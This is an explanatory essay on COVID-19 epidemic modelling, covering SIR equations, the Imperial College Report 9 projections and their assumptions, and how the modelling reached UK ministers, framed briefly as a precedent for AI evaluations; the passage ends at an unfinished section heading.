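# COVID-19 epidemic modelling as a precedent for urgent policy built on rough models, and its lessons for AI evaluations

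## How an epidemic model works and what it can be asked

In the first months of 2020, COVID-19 spread from Wuhan to nearly every country. There was no vaccine, and governments had to decide whether to order whole populations to stay at home. They turned to epidemiologists, whose mathematical models of transmission nobody could yet check against the outcome. Infections were growing exponentially and deaths lagged them by weeks, so while a government waited for better data, infections it could not yet see kept multiplying.

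AI evaluations are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers and regulators may have to decide on a release or a safeguard before anyone has shown how well these tests track real danger. Governments faced a similar problem at national scale when they used epidemic models during COVID-19, and researchers have since studied the results in detail.

### Growth and delay

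Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. R0 is its value at the start, in a population with no immunity and no countermeasures. An epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. R0 depends on the population as well as the virus, as King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Microbial Primer*; for measles it ranges from 12 to 18. For COVID-19, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, found published estimates from 1.4 to 6.49, though most official sources put it between 2 and 3.

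A non-pharmaceutical intervention (NPI) is a measure, other than a drug or vaccine, that reduces transmission, such as home isolation or school closure. The most drastic NPI is a lockdown, a legally enforced order to stay at home with limited exceptions. Mitigation means using NPIs to slow an epidemic while R stays above 1, whereas suppression means using them to push R below 1 so that infections fall.

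R does not measure how quickly an epidemic grows. Epidemiologists measure that with the doubling time, the time it takes the number of infections to double while growth is exponential. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* calculates it as the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the daily growth rate. Pellis and colleagues measured a growth rate of about 0.24 a day in UK confirmed cases in mid-March 2020, which means cases were doubling in just under three days. Their average for Europe was also about three days, compared with the five to seven days reported in most of the early literature.

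The infection fatality ratio (IFR) is the share of all infected people, detected or not, who die. It is hard to estimate early in an epidemic because nobody knows how many infections went undetected. According to *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of the UK's technical report on the pandemic, modellers used unusual sources to estimate it, including the February 2020 outbreak on the Diamond Princess cruise ship.

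Combining these quantities shows the trouble with waiting. Suppose, in round numbers, that 1% of infected people die, 18 days after infection, and that infections double every three days. One death today then points to 100 infections 18 days ago. Daily infections have doubled six times since, so about 6,400 people catch the virus today for each person who dies. If the doubling time is really six days, the figure is 800, so a three-day error in the doubling time changes the estimate eightfold. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, recommend back-of-the-envelope calculations like this while an outbreak is still growing exponentially, but consider them generally unreliable more than two weeks ahead.

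The same delay hides the effect of government measures. From 13 March the UK tested people with symptoms only if they later needed hospital care, which came roughly ten days after infection, with five days of incubation and five of illness. Pellis and colleagues found that confirmed cases in both the UK and Italy kept to their old exponential path for about nine days after the first substantial national measure. With cases doubling every three days, that is an eightfold rise. A government that tries a mild measure and waits to see its effect before trying a stronger one faces a rise of that size each time.

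They also argue that R0 was the wrong number for deciding when to act. From a growth rate of 0.25 a day, they could derive values of R0 between 2 and 5, depending mainly on how much transmission they assumed happened before symptoms. R0 determines how much transmission a country must prevent (half if R0 is 2, three quarters if it is 4), but not how soon it must act.

### The susceptible–infected–recovered model

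Models that represent transmission itself go back to Ronald Ross in 1910 and Kermack and McKendrick in 1927, whose work is credited with founding the discipline in *Modeling Effects of Spatial Heterogeneities and Layered Exposure Interventions*. The simplest version divides a population into three groups: a fraction *s* still susceptible, a fraction *i* infected and infectious, and a fraction *r* "recovered", meaning those who can no longer catch or spread the disease, including the dead.

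Each infectious person has β contacts a day of the kind that would pass on the virus. Only a fraction *s* of those contacts are with people who can still catch it, so new infections per day come to β·s·i. Infectious people leave their group at a rate γ, which makes the average infectious period 1/γ days. That is the whole model:

ds/dt = −β·s·i

di/dt = β·s·i − γ·i

dr/dt = γ·i

During the 1/γ days that a person is infectious, they make β contacts a day that would infect a susceptible person, so R0 = β/γ. At the start, almost everyone is susceptible, and infections grow at the rate β − γ = γ·(R0 − 1). The speed of growth therefore depends on the infectious period as well as R0. If R0 is 2.4, infections double about every two and a half days when the infectious period is five days, and about every five days when it is ten.

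Growth stops when each case produces exactly one more, which happens when R0·s = 1. For R0 = 2.4, this happens once 58% of people have had the virus. Epidemiologists call this share, 1 − 1/R0, the herd immunity threshold. Many people are still infectious at that point, so the virus keeps spreading, but at a declining rate.

To find where it does end, divide the first equation by the third. Time drops out, leaving ds/dr = −R0·s, and the solution, starting from a population in which nearly everyone is susceptible, is s = exp(−R0·r). At the end nobody is infectious. If *z* is the share who ever caught the virus, then r = z and s = 1 − z, and so

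z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

*The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks* (2023) gives the same equation written for the share who escape infection. Because *z* appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value and feed the result back in. With R0 = 2.4, a guess of 0.50 gives 0.70, which gives 0.81, then 0.86, then 0.87, and settles at 0.88, so about 88% of the population catches the virus. In a country of 60 million with an IFR of 1%, that is about 530,000 deaths. This assumes that nobody changes their behaviour in the meantime, which is a large assumption.

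*Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), the Imperial College paper better known as Report 9, reports 81% for the same R0, using a simulation with households, schools and workplaces. Such structure tends to lower the figure. Someone ill at home keeps meeting the same few people, and once they have caught the virus, meeting them again spreads it no further. People with many contacts also tend to catch it early, and those still uninfected are then harder to infect, on average, than the original population. *The impact of household structure on disease-induced herd immunity* cites a calculation by Britton and colleagues for R0 = 2.5, in which differences in age and social activity lower the level of infection that produces herd immunity from 60% to 43%.

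The effect of population structure depends on what the modeller holds equal when comparing models. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that if two populations have the same average susceptibility, the one in which everybody is alike has the larger epidemic. If they instead have the same harmonic mean, an average that gives more weight to the least susceptible, the order can reverse. *Stochastic SIR epidemics in a population with households and schools* warns against directly comparing R0 values from differently structured models, because R0 has a different meaning in each. So the seven-point difference between 88% and 81% is in the expected direction, but it isn't a clean measurement of the effect of households and schools.

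### Compartments, individuals and curves

The model above is compartmental, meaning that it treats everyone in a group, or compartment, as interchangeable. Modellers can add compartments for people who carry the virus but cannot yet pass it on, or for separate age groups. The equations stay short enough for an outsider to read, and a laptop solves them in moments.

An individual-based simulation, the kind used for Report 9, gives each person an age, a household, a school or workplace, and a state of infection, then draws transmission events at random along the household, school and workplace links. This design is attractive for policy because a modeller can close the schools in the simulation and leave the offices open. But somebody has to supply a number for everything, including how much more families mix at home when the schools shut. *Accounting for uncertainty during a pandemic* observes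 that such models are often difficult or impossible to fit to data, and *Chapter 5* notes that each added dimension increases the need for data and computing, as well as the scope for coding errors.

The third design does not model transmission. In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, fitted an S-shaped curve to each place's running total of deaths. *Projecting the course of COVID-19 in Turkey* explains that the basic curve has three adjustable numbers: the eventual total, the steepness of the rise and the day of the peak. None of them represents contacts or immunity. The curve's shape was based on places the virus had reached earlier, chiefly China and Italy. Those places had locked down, so the fit included the effects of their lockdowns. In *Wrong but Useful*, Holmdahl and Buckee (2020) judge purely statistical models like this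 useful for a few weeks ahead, but generally unsuited to predicting when an epidemic will peak, whether it will return, or how well an intervention works. According to *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, IHME published forecasts from the pure curve fit between 25 March and 29 April, then switched on 4 May to a hybrid with compartments.

Iranzo and Pérez-González (2021), in *Epidemiological models and COVID-19*, compare compartmental and individual-based models for prediction, explanation and intervention, and conclude that the choice between them has to be made case by case. For example, a hospital manager estimating how many beds will be needed next week needs different things from a model than a minister deciding about schools.

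### Scenario, forecast, counterfactual

A forecast describes what is expected to happen, while a scenario projection describes what would happen under certain assumptions, which may or may not hold. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) call these unconditional and conditional predictions in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*. The two look identical on a graph, as a line of deaths against dates, and this led to much confusion over the IHME model.

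In early April 2020, the IHME model put US deaths in the first wave at about 60,000. By the end of May the country had counted 107,000, and the press had long since dismissed the model. Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, objects that the death toll cannot refute the projection, because the web page was headed "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020" and that never happened in the United States. IHME's director weakened this defence by telling a reporter that "we were willing to make a forecast". Schroeder also explains that a minister deciding on a lockdown should not want a forecast, because the forecaster has to guess what the minister will do and build that guess into the answer.

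What counts as an error depends on whether the claim is a forecast or a scenario projection. A forecast can be scored against events, and if the forecaster gives 95% intervals, about 95% of outcomes should fall inside them. A scenario projection can miss because its assumptions didn't hold or because the model was wrong. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) therefore separate how closely the assumptions matched reality from how well the model would have done had they matched perfectly. A missed number is evidence against the model only to the extent that the assumptions came true. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* points out that they will not come true when a frightening projection moves people to act.

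A modeller who makes only conditional statements can never be wrong if the conditions are never quite met. Governments were using the numbers to judge what lay ahead, even though "modelling is not forecasting", as *Chapter 5* reasonably insists. Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, who produced such projections for the British government, set a stricter standard in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (2022). They agree that projections are not forecasts, but say that projections must stay broadly consistent with the real epidemic to be of any use in planning.

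A counterfactual estimate describes what would have happened under a different decision. Schroeder derives one from the IHME figures. If the projection was sound, the failure to enact strict distancing caused 107,000 minus 60,000, or about 47,000, COVID-19 deaths in the United States by the end of May. Any error in that estimate would lie in the 60,000, the projected toll under strict distancing. That toll can't be observed because the United States didn't enact strict distancing, so a critic has to challenge it indirectly, through the model's assumptions or the experience of places that did.

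### Rerunning, varying, validating

Saying that a model "checks out" can mean several things. Its results are reproducible if others can get them from the same code and data. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files behind Report 9's main UK tables, with a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an outsider reruns the code. Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's inputs to see how much its outputs change. The most useful form for a decision-maker tests whether the *ranking* of the options changes, since an uncertain death toll may not matter much if the same policy ranks best across all the inputs tested. Runge and colleagues class this form as a value-of-information design.

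Validation means checking that a model is accurate about what it is used to judge. *Mathematical models and analysis tools for risk assessment of unnatural epidemics* ties validation to the model's intended use, so a model can be valid for predicting next week's hospital admissions but not next winter's.

A model can pass the first two checks and fail this one. Any reader with a calculator can reproduce the 88% above, and varying R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 moves it only from 80% to 90%. But if frightened people choose to stay at home, the true figure could be far lower. Varying R0 would not reveal this, because the equations leave out voluntary changes in behaviour. Holmdahl and Buckee point out that modellers seldom present the uncertainty in a model's structure, even though it matters as much as the uncertainty in its inputs. Only observation of a real epidemic can resolve this structural uncertainty,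 and in March 2020 there was very little to observe.

Far more evidence about the modelling is now available. Minutes and testimony record what ministers received and when, and other teams have rerun the Imperial code with different inputs. Researchers have scored forecasts against events and estimated the effects of the lockdowns. Philosophers and statisticians have debated whether governments should act on unvalidated models, and auditors have counted how many modellers share their code and data.

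## What the Imperial College report of 16 March 2020 assumed and projected

Much of this evidence concerns *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), a 20-page document with 31 authors. *Report 9* simulated the effects of COVID-19 on Great Britain and the United States under various combinations of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs). It concluded that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals and that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". Its inputs ranged from national census data to a personal communication from one professor.

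### A simulated country

The team adapted its simulation, CovidSim, from code for pandemic influenza, which it had also extended to Ebola. The team's leader, Ferguson (2023), explained this in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, his evidence to the UK's public inquiry. The program divides a map of the country into one-kilometre squares and fills them with simulated people to match the census. Data on class sizes, workplace sizes and commuting distances determine who goes to which school or workplace. In the wider community, the virus is more likely to pass between people who live close together.

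Ferguson and colleagues assumed that people make twice as many contacts in schools as elsewhere, in order to reproduce the rates at which children caught influenza in past pandemics. In the resulting model, about a third of transmission happens in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community. They report that these contact patterns match surveys of social mixing. Such surveys record who meets whom, so they could not show where a new coronavirus was spreading.

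Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues used nearly the same split in the influenza version of the model, in *Strategies for mitigating an influenza pandemic* (2006). They warned that closing schools would have more effect in the model if schools and workplaces accounted for more of the transmission, and called for better data on this. Report 9 also assumes that children pass on the virus as readily as adults.

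### Where the inputs came from

The team took R0 to be 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They set the generation time, the average gap between a person's infection and the infections that person causes, at 6.5 days. With an R0 of 2.4, infections then double about every five days. The team used the same doubling time for the infections that start the simulated epidemic in early January, and scaled the number of those infections so that the model reproduced the deaths each country had recorded by 14 March. Pellis and colleagues found that confirmed UK cases doubled much faster, every three days.

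In the model, a third of infected people have no symptoms, and those with symptoms are 50% more infectious than those without. Infectiousness also varies greatly from person to person, so a few people cause many of the infections. People who recover cannot catch the virus again in the short term.

The IFR was harder to estimate, because most infections in Wuhan had gone undetected. Ferguson describes how the team used test results from 12 flights that took foreign citizens home from the city between 29 January and 8 February. Everyone on board was tested, with or without symptoms, and the results suggested that about 1% of Wuhan's population was infected at the peak. The team assumed that an infected person tests positive for 14 days, so about one fourteenth of the people who would test positive on a given day were newly infected. Comparing that estimate of daily infections with the official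 count suggested that the authorities were detecting only one infection in 19, with an uncertainty range from one in 10 to one in 35.

The team estimated that 18% of detected cases would die. Dividing by 19 gives a little under 1%, and on 10 February they published an IFR for China of 0.8–0.9%. With more data, they lowered this to 0.7% in early March. They then raised it to 0.9% to account for Britain's older population (95% interval 0.4% to 1.4%). The calculation assumed that China was detecting every death. Ferguson preferred it to an estimate from the Diamond Princess because cruise passengers are healthier than other people their age.

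This estimate has held up fairly well. Ferguson lists later studies of the first wave in the UK and calls them all "broadly compatible" with it. One put the IFR in England at 0.9% excluding deaths in care homes and 1.43% including them. The other figures he cites run from 1.07% to 1.57%, so the true value was probably in the upper part of the team's interval or slightly beyond it. The IFR estimates in Report 9 also vary enormously by age, from 0.002% for children under ten to 9.3% for people aged 80 or over.

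The hospital inputs had weaker evidence. Ferguson and colleagues estimated from Chinese data that 4.4% of infected people in Britain would need hospital care. They assumed that 30% of those patients would need critical care, citing a personal communication from Professor Nicholas Hart about early cases in the UK, China and Italy. They also assumed that half of the critical-care patients would die, based on "expert clinical opinion". These numbers imply that 1.3% of infected people need critical care and about 0.66% die in it. The team then adjusted the death rate among the remaining hospital patients to bring the overall death rate to 0.9%. The 30% therefore affects the model's projected bed demand but not its projected deaths.

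Imperial College London's *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020), an earlier version of the projections dated 2 March, projected 488,000 deaths with no measures and a peak requirement of 101,000 critical-care beds. Two weeks later, Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths and 180,000 beds. The projected death toll had hardly changed, but the team had roughly doubled its estimate of critical-care demand after seeing the experience of Italy and the UK.

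### Assumptions about behaviour

To simulate an NPI, the team changed how often people meet in each setting. They also had to decide how many people would comply.

| Measure | Contacts at home | Other contacts | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home isolation of people with symptoms, 7 days | Unchanged | Down 75% | 70% |
| Quarantine of their households, 14 days | Doubled | Down 75% in the community | 50% |
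| Social distancing of over-70s | Up 25% | Down 50% at work, 75% elsewhere | 75% |
| Social distancing of everyone | Up 25% | Down 25% at work, unchanged at school, down 75% elsewhere | No rate given |
| Closure of all schools and 75% of universities | Up 50% for students' families | Up 25% in the community | No rate given |

Ferguson and colleagues describe these values as "plausible and largely conservative (i.e. pessimistic)". They say that the model reproduces the effects seen in epidemiological studies and contact surveys, though they cite no study at that point. They present all three compliance rates as assumptions and give no source for them.

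Several of the values predate COVID-19. Ferguson and colleagues assumed in 2006 that half of households would comply with quarantine, and that those households would have 75% fewer contacts outside and twice as many at home. They also assumed in that paper that closing schools would increase contacts by 50% at home and 25% in the community. Assumed compliance with home isolation was 65% in the table of 2 March and 70% in Report 9.

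It was reasonable to reuse such numbers when nothing better existed. But the model was most detailed on where people live and work, for which there were good data, and relied on judgement for what governments most needed to know, how people would respond when told to stay at home. Suppression depended on social distancing of the whole population, which had the least precedent of any measure in the report. The report acknowledges that nobody had tried anything so disruptive for so long.

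### The death toll by hand

The model projected that, with no measures and no change in behaviour, 81% of the population would catch the virus and deaths would peak after about three months. It projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting any extra deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals. Ferguson and colleagues called this scenario "unlikely", since people would protect themselves to some extent without being told.

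Nobody needs a simulation to get close to this number. For Great Britain, with about 65 million people:

deaths = population × share infected × IFR

65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000

That is 7% below the published figure. Rounding may explain part of the gap, because an IFR of 0.94% would round to 0.9% and give about 495,000 deaths. For the United States, 2.2 million deaths in a population of about 330 million imply an IFR of roughly 0.8%, which fits its younger population.

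Ferguson did the same calculation for the inquiry, multiplying 80% of the UK population by 0.9–1% to get about 500,000 deaths. He says that any of the models British government advisers were using would have projected at least 80% of people infected at an R0 of 2.5 or more. *Transmission dynamics reveal the impracticality of COVID-19 herd immunity strategies* uses a much simpler compartmental model, divided by age but not by place, and arrives at similar but lower figures of 77% infected and about 410,000 deaths in the UK.

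With the ends of the IFR interval, the formula gives a toll of about 210,000 at 0.4% and about 740,000 at 1.4%. Report 9 does not include this range and gives 510,000 without an interval. Uncertainty about R0 had a smaller effect on the toll. In the report's own runs, raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increased the toll from 410,000 to 550,000.

The most famous number in the report therefore depended little on how CovidSim modelled households and schools, and faults in that part of the model could not have changed it much. The more serious weakness is that both the simulation and the hand calculation left out voluntary changes in behaviour. The simulation was needed to compare policies and to estimate how many patients would need a bed at the same time.

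### The best that mitigation could do

Ferguson and colleagues assumed that mitigation measures would stay in force for three months, or four for distancing by the over-70s. In their model, the combination of home isolation, household quarantine and distancing by the over-70s saved the most lives, halving deaths and cutting peak demand for critical care by two thirds. They still projected about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain and 1.1–1.2 million in the United States, even if every patient received treatment.

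In the report's detailed results, peak demand under this package is about 60,000 intensive care unit (ICU) beds. The report puts surge capacity, the most that British hospitals could provide in an emergency, at about 5,000 beds, so demand would be 12 times capacity. The text gives the more familiar figure of "at least 8-fold", which the report links to the more optimistic of the critical-care scenarios it examined.

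A minister could doubt the projection of 510,000 deaths and still accept that this mitigation package would overwhelm intensive care. If the need for critical care is proportional to the IFR, then at the bottom of the interval, 0.4%, the peak would be about 27,000 beds, still more than five times capacity. Demand would fit within 5,000 beds only if the IFR were at most about 0.075%, far below anything the team thought likely. Ferguson similarly says that an IFR of 0.1%, with about 50,000 deaths, would have made mitigation a more viable option. Even the table of 2 March, which used lower estimates of critical-care need, had a peak of 28,800 beds under its strictest package.

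However, voluntary behaviour could weaken this argument. If people had cut their contacts well beyond what the government asked, the peak would have been lower and later, and the mitigation runs do not include that possibility.

### Why closing schools raised projected deaths

In one set of results, adding a measure raises projected deaths, which looks like a mistake. Adding school and university closure to the best mitigation package raises them from about 258,000 to between 347,000 and 363,000, depending on when the measures begin. Adding social distancing of the whole population to home isolation and household quarantine raises them from 349,000 to between 415,000 and 443,000.

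The three-month limit explains this. When a package strong enough to stop the first wave ends, the population is still well short of herd immunity, and enough virus is circulating to start another wave. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) followed the epidemic by age group in a later version of the code. Without school closure, there was a single wave, mostly among younger people, while the over-70s were distancing. With school closure, the first wave was small, but the end of the closure set off a second wave among the young, and a third, deadlier wave reached elderly people when their own distancing ended.

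In all these mitigation runs, the epidemic stopped only when immunity was widespread, so the death toll depended on who had caught the virus by then. School closure prevented infections among people at little risk during the months when those at high risk were best protected. Rice and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that children kept out of school infect older relatives at home, but raising the infection rate at home to an extreme level made little difference.

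*The Effects of School Closures on Influenza Outbreaks and Pandemics*, a review of simulation studies, includes an influenza model that had produced a similar result through a different mechanism. In that model, closing schools could raise deaths by almost 10%, on the assumption that closures shifted transmission towards older people, who were more likely to die.

The team wrote that the relative effectiveness of the policies was insensitive to whether local triggers counted total cases or cases per head, to R0 between 2.0 and 2.6, and to an IFR between 0.25% and 1.0% (their own upper limit was 1.4%). The same package does reduce deaths the most in every mitigation case they tabulated, but the claim is too strong for hospital beds. At an R0 of 2.4, adding school closure lowers the peak from 60,000 ICU beds to between 35,000 and 57,000, but at an R0 of 2.2, with measures starting at the earliest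 point considered, it raises the peak from 50,000 to 83,000. The lower R0 makes the closure more effective for three months, which leaves more people for the virus to infect afterwards.

School closure does reduce deaths in the model if a government keeps the epidemic suppressed until a vaccine arrives, because this prevents the later waves.

### Suppression by trigger

The authors warned that suppression would have to continue until a vaccine was available, which could take 18 months or more. Since governments might need to keep their policies in place for many months, the team also simulated one that switches the most disruptive measures on and off over two years. Home isolation and household quarantine stay in force throughout. Social distancing of the whole population and the closure of schools and universities depend on how many people with COVID-19 hospitals newly diagnose in intensive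 care each week:

1. When the weekly number rises above an "on" trigger, such as 100, the government imposes distancing and closes schools.
2. ICU cases keep rising for two to three weeks, because the people arriving caught the virus before the measures began. Then they fall.
3. When the weekly number drops below an "off" trigger, usually a quarter of the "on" trigger, the government lifts the measures.
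4. Infections grow again, and the cycle repeats.

The team chose ICU cases because testing was most complete among the sickest patients. The drawback is the delay, which makes the choice of trigger important. With R0 at 2.4 and all four measures available, Ferguson and colleagues projected these results for Great Britain over two years:

| "On" trigger (new ICU cases a week) | Deaths | Peak ICU beds | Share of time with social distancing |
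|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |
| 200 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
| 300 | 34,000 | 4,000 | 74% |
| 400 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 71% |

If cases double every five days, weekly ICU cases in an unchecked epidemic rise from 60 to 400 in about two weeks. Waiting for 400 each time before starting distancing multiplies deaths by more than four and only reduces the time spent under distancing from 78% to 71% of the two years. Lifting measures sooner also increases deaths, from 39,000 to 51,000 when the "on" trigger is 400 and the "off" trigger is raised from a quarter of that number to three quarters.

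The report is less consistent about the minimum that suppression required. The summary lists social distancing of everyone, home isolation and household quarantine, and adds that school closure "may" be needed. The discussion lists distancing, home isolation and school closure as the minimum. The summary's package without school closure is not enough at the report's central R0 estimate of 2.4, where it leads to between 85,000 and 98,000 projected deaths and a peak demand of about 10,000 ICU beds, twice the surge capacity. It stays within capacity only at an R0 of 2.0.

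None of these packages represented the lockdown that the UK imposed a week later. Social distancing in the model reduces contacts at work by only a quarter. Report 9 mentions "a complete lockdown", which would also stop people going to work, only as something stronger than all four measures combined. As Rice and colleagues point out, many people wrongly believe that Report 9 modelled the lockdown.

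### Omissions and admitted uncertainty

Ferguson and colleagues state that they do not consider the ethical or economic implications of either strategy. They warn that suppression carries "enormous social and economic costs", which may damage health, but they do not estimate them. According to Ferguson, CovidSim never included economic effects. Imperial developed a separate model, Daedalus, that divided the economy into 63 sectors and calculated lost output alongside infections.

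The model also left out care homes, which the team added in May 2020, after the first wave had made their importance obvious. The omission dated from the influenza work of 2006, when Ferguson and colleagues left out care homes, prisons and healthcare settings for lack of data, and made no projections for face masks for the same reason. Report 9 does not simulate mask-wearing or contact tracing either. It mentions South Korea's testing and tracing as something a country could adopt once case numbers had fallen.

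Apart from matching the number of deaths up to 14 March, the team had not fitted CovidSim to data from the epidemic. According to Ferguson's inventory of Imperial's models, they did so only after Report 9. He explains that large individual-based simulations take too much computing power to refit continually as new data arrive. Random variation was a minor problem, since Rice and colleagues found that deaths varied by about 5% between runs that differed only in their random numbers. Averaging many runs removes that variation but does not correct a wrong assumption that all the runs share.

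The report acknowledges much of this. It describes "very large uncertainties" about transmission, how well the policies would work and how far people would change their behaviour unprompted. It could not specify how long the first period of restrictions would have to last, beyond several months, and it calls long-term success for suppression "not at all certain". It gives these warnings in words, but its tables show single numbers.

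There was also some confusion about whether the projections were forecasts. When the British government put Ferguson and colleagues' paper on its website in June 2020, it told readers to treat the results as illustrations of what followed from a set of assumptions, not as a forecast, and noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed. Calling the results illustrations is fair, since every projection in the paper depends on a stated policy and stated compliance. But Ferguson and colleagues had repeatedly written "we predict", including about the 510,000 deaths, and a reader in March could easily have taken the numbers as forecasts.

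The simulations in the Imperial College report supported the claim that mitigation would exceed hospital capacity many times over, but they could not by themselves show that suppression was the "only viable strategy". That conclusion also requires assuming that no government could tolerate such an overload, whatever the cost of suppression. Many people would have agreed, but the assumption is a judgement about values and costs, which the report excluded from its analysis.

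## How the modelling reached ministers: minutes, testimony and the public inquiry

Ministers were responsible for deciding how much strain on hospitals Britain could tolerate. Yet Ferguson testified that he never spoke or wrote to a minister during the pandemic. His team's results reached ministers through two committees and two senior officials. Until mid-March, those committees were working on how to delay and lower the peak of the epidemic, a narrower question than the one in Report 9.

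The evidence of how the modelling reached ministers consists of minutes, emails and testimony. The minutes of the main committee, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), are brief. The government released those for the important meeting of 13 March, *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), only at the end of May. *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) says that SAGE's minutes gave more space to agreement than to differences of opinion. Ferguson's account is far more detailed, but he wrote it three years later and had a reputation to defend. The emails he quotes from early 2020 are better evidence of what he thought at the time.

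### From research group to minister

The modelling began in university groups, especially those at Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM). The groups took their results to SPI-M-O, a government committee of epidemic modellers. SPI-M-O compared the results and wrote consensus statements for SAGE, which first met on 22 January 2020. Mark Woolhouse, a member of SPI-M-O, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he joined the committee in about the third week of that month, when Graham Medley was its chair or co-chair.

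Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chaired SAGE together and advised ministers. The public inquiry's chair, Hallett (2025), explains in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that SAGE's job was to offer a consensus view on scientific matters and leave policy to the government. Civil servants also attended its meetings to listen and, where it helped, to tell the scientists about the government's work (*SAGE 13 minutes*, 2020).

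Ferguson describes a "Chinese wall" between the independent scientists on SAGE and COBR, the government's emergency committee. The people who knew the models best were therefore absent when ministers discussed how to act on the results. He believes that Whitty and Vallance understood the uncertainties well, from the caveats in the papers and from talking to the modellers, but it is harder to establish how much of this understanding reached the cabinet.

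Consulting several groups was meant to guard against any one group's mistakes. Ferguson says that Britain involved more modelling groups than any other country, and that many countries relied on one. But he says that in the early months only Imperial and LSHTM had well-developed models of how NPIs would affect COVID-19. He and John Edmunds of LSHTM summarised their own teams' work for SAGE, and he concedes that they were "clearly" not independent of that work. In February 2020, a consensus on the effects of NPIs therefore depended largely on two teams.

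### Asking how to delay the peak

On 29 January, Whitty emailed Ferguson and Edmunds to say that it would be "really useful" to model ways of delaying the upswing of an epidemic. Ferguson replied that so much was unknown that his team could do little more than explore scenarios, which people might misinterpret. SPI-M-O's first papers on NPIs, on 3 and 10 February, covered school closures, mass gatherings and masks. When SAGE discussed the papers on 13 February, it considered these measures only as ways to delay the peak.

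Suppression was missing from the plans that Britain had inherited, which were for influenza, and SAGE had not considered and rejected it. Ferguson, who had worked on such plans for years, cannot recall discussing long-term suppression of a pandemic with British or American health officials before 2020. The plans did not even aim to keep patient numbers within the capacity of the National Health Service (NHS). They assumed, sometimes implicitly, that doctors would ration treatment by extreme triage.

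China provided the first evidence that suppression was possible. Ferguson at first doubted that the restrictions there would push R below 1, but the Chinese case data had persuaded him by the third week of February. Northern Italy's restrictions then convinced him that a European country could do the same.

He still did not advocate lockdown. On 21 February, as news arrived of local transmission in Lombardy, he warned Whitty and Vallance by email that without a strategy of its own the government might be "bounced" into copying Italy's response, which he considered unsustainable and very costly. He wanted the government to stop relying on border measures and prepare for mitigation. Whitty disagreed that local spread was inevitable and thought it too early to talk of ending containment, the policy of finding and isolating imported cases.

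### The paper of 25 February

Four days later, Imperial gave SAGE a paper that used CovidSim to compare combinations of four measures: closing schools and universities, isolating cases at home, isolating their households, and social distancing by everyone. Each policy lasted six months. For social distancing, the team assumed the same cuts in contacts it later used in Report 9.

The team admitted in the paper that closing schools was the only one of the four measures whose effect it could estimate reliably. For the others it lacked good evidence even from influenza, so it chose plausible values. Report 9 later called its assumptions plausible and largely conservative, which is much more reassuring, but the evidence about social distancing had hardly improved in the three weeks between the two papers. In a rapid review for SAGE on 3 March, researchers from Imperial and LSHTM still found the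 data on NPIs against COVID-19 sparse.

In the simulations, the most aggressive packages could slow the epidemic dramatically or push R below 1 while they were in force. The modellers saw this as a drawback, because such measures would "merely push all transmission to the period after they are lifted", without much reducing the peak or total infections. Whitty's immediate reaction was similar. He worried that strong measures would move the epidemic into the autumn or winter, when the NHS would also be treating other respiratory infections. For the next two weeks, SAGE asked for modelling of policies that would flatten the curve without causing a second peak.

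The paper also had no figures for deaths or hospital patients, because the team had not finished estimating how severe the disease was at each age. Ferguson believes that SAGE understood the likely death toll if the IFR was anywhere near 1%, but the paper presented suppression as a way of postponing infections without showing how they would affect hospitals.

Reuters journalists Grey and MacAskill reported in April 2020 that the government's scientific committees had not studied a stringent lockdown until mid-March. This is roughly right about the policies the committees considered, but Imperial had already modelled packages of measures that would suppress the first wave in papers for SAGE on 25 February and 5 March.

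The choice of goal also determined the advice on timing. A government that wants to suppress an epidemic should always act as early as possible, but one that wants to mitigate it by flattening the peak should wait, ideally until about a month before the peak, because measures that start too soon may end before they have done much good. On 3 March, SAGE asked SPI-M-O for the best time to introduce mitigation measures, and the modellers began comparing thresholds for starting them. Ferguson says that SAGE assumed mitigation in all its discussions of timing before 13 March. The advice to wait could therefore be sound for mitigation but dangerous if the government later found that it wanted suppression.

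### Three weeks to agree on a fatality estimate

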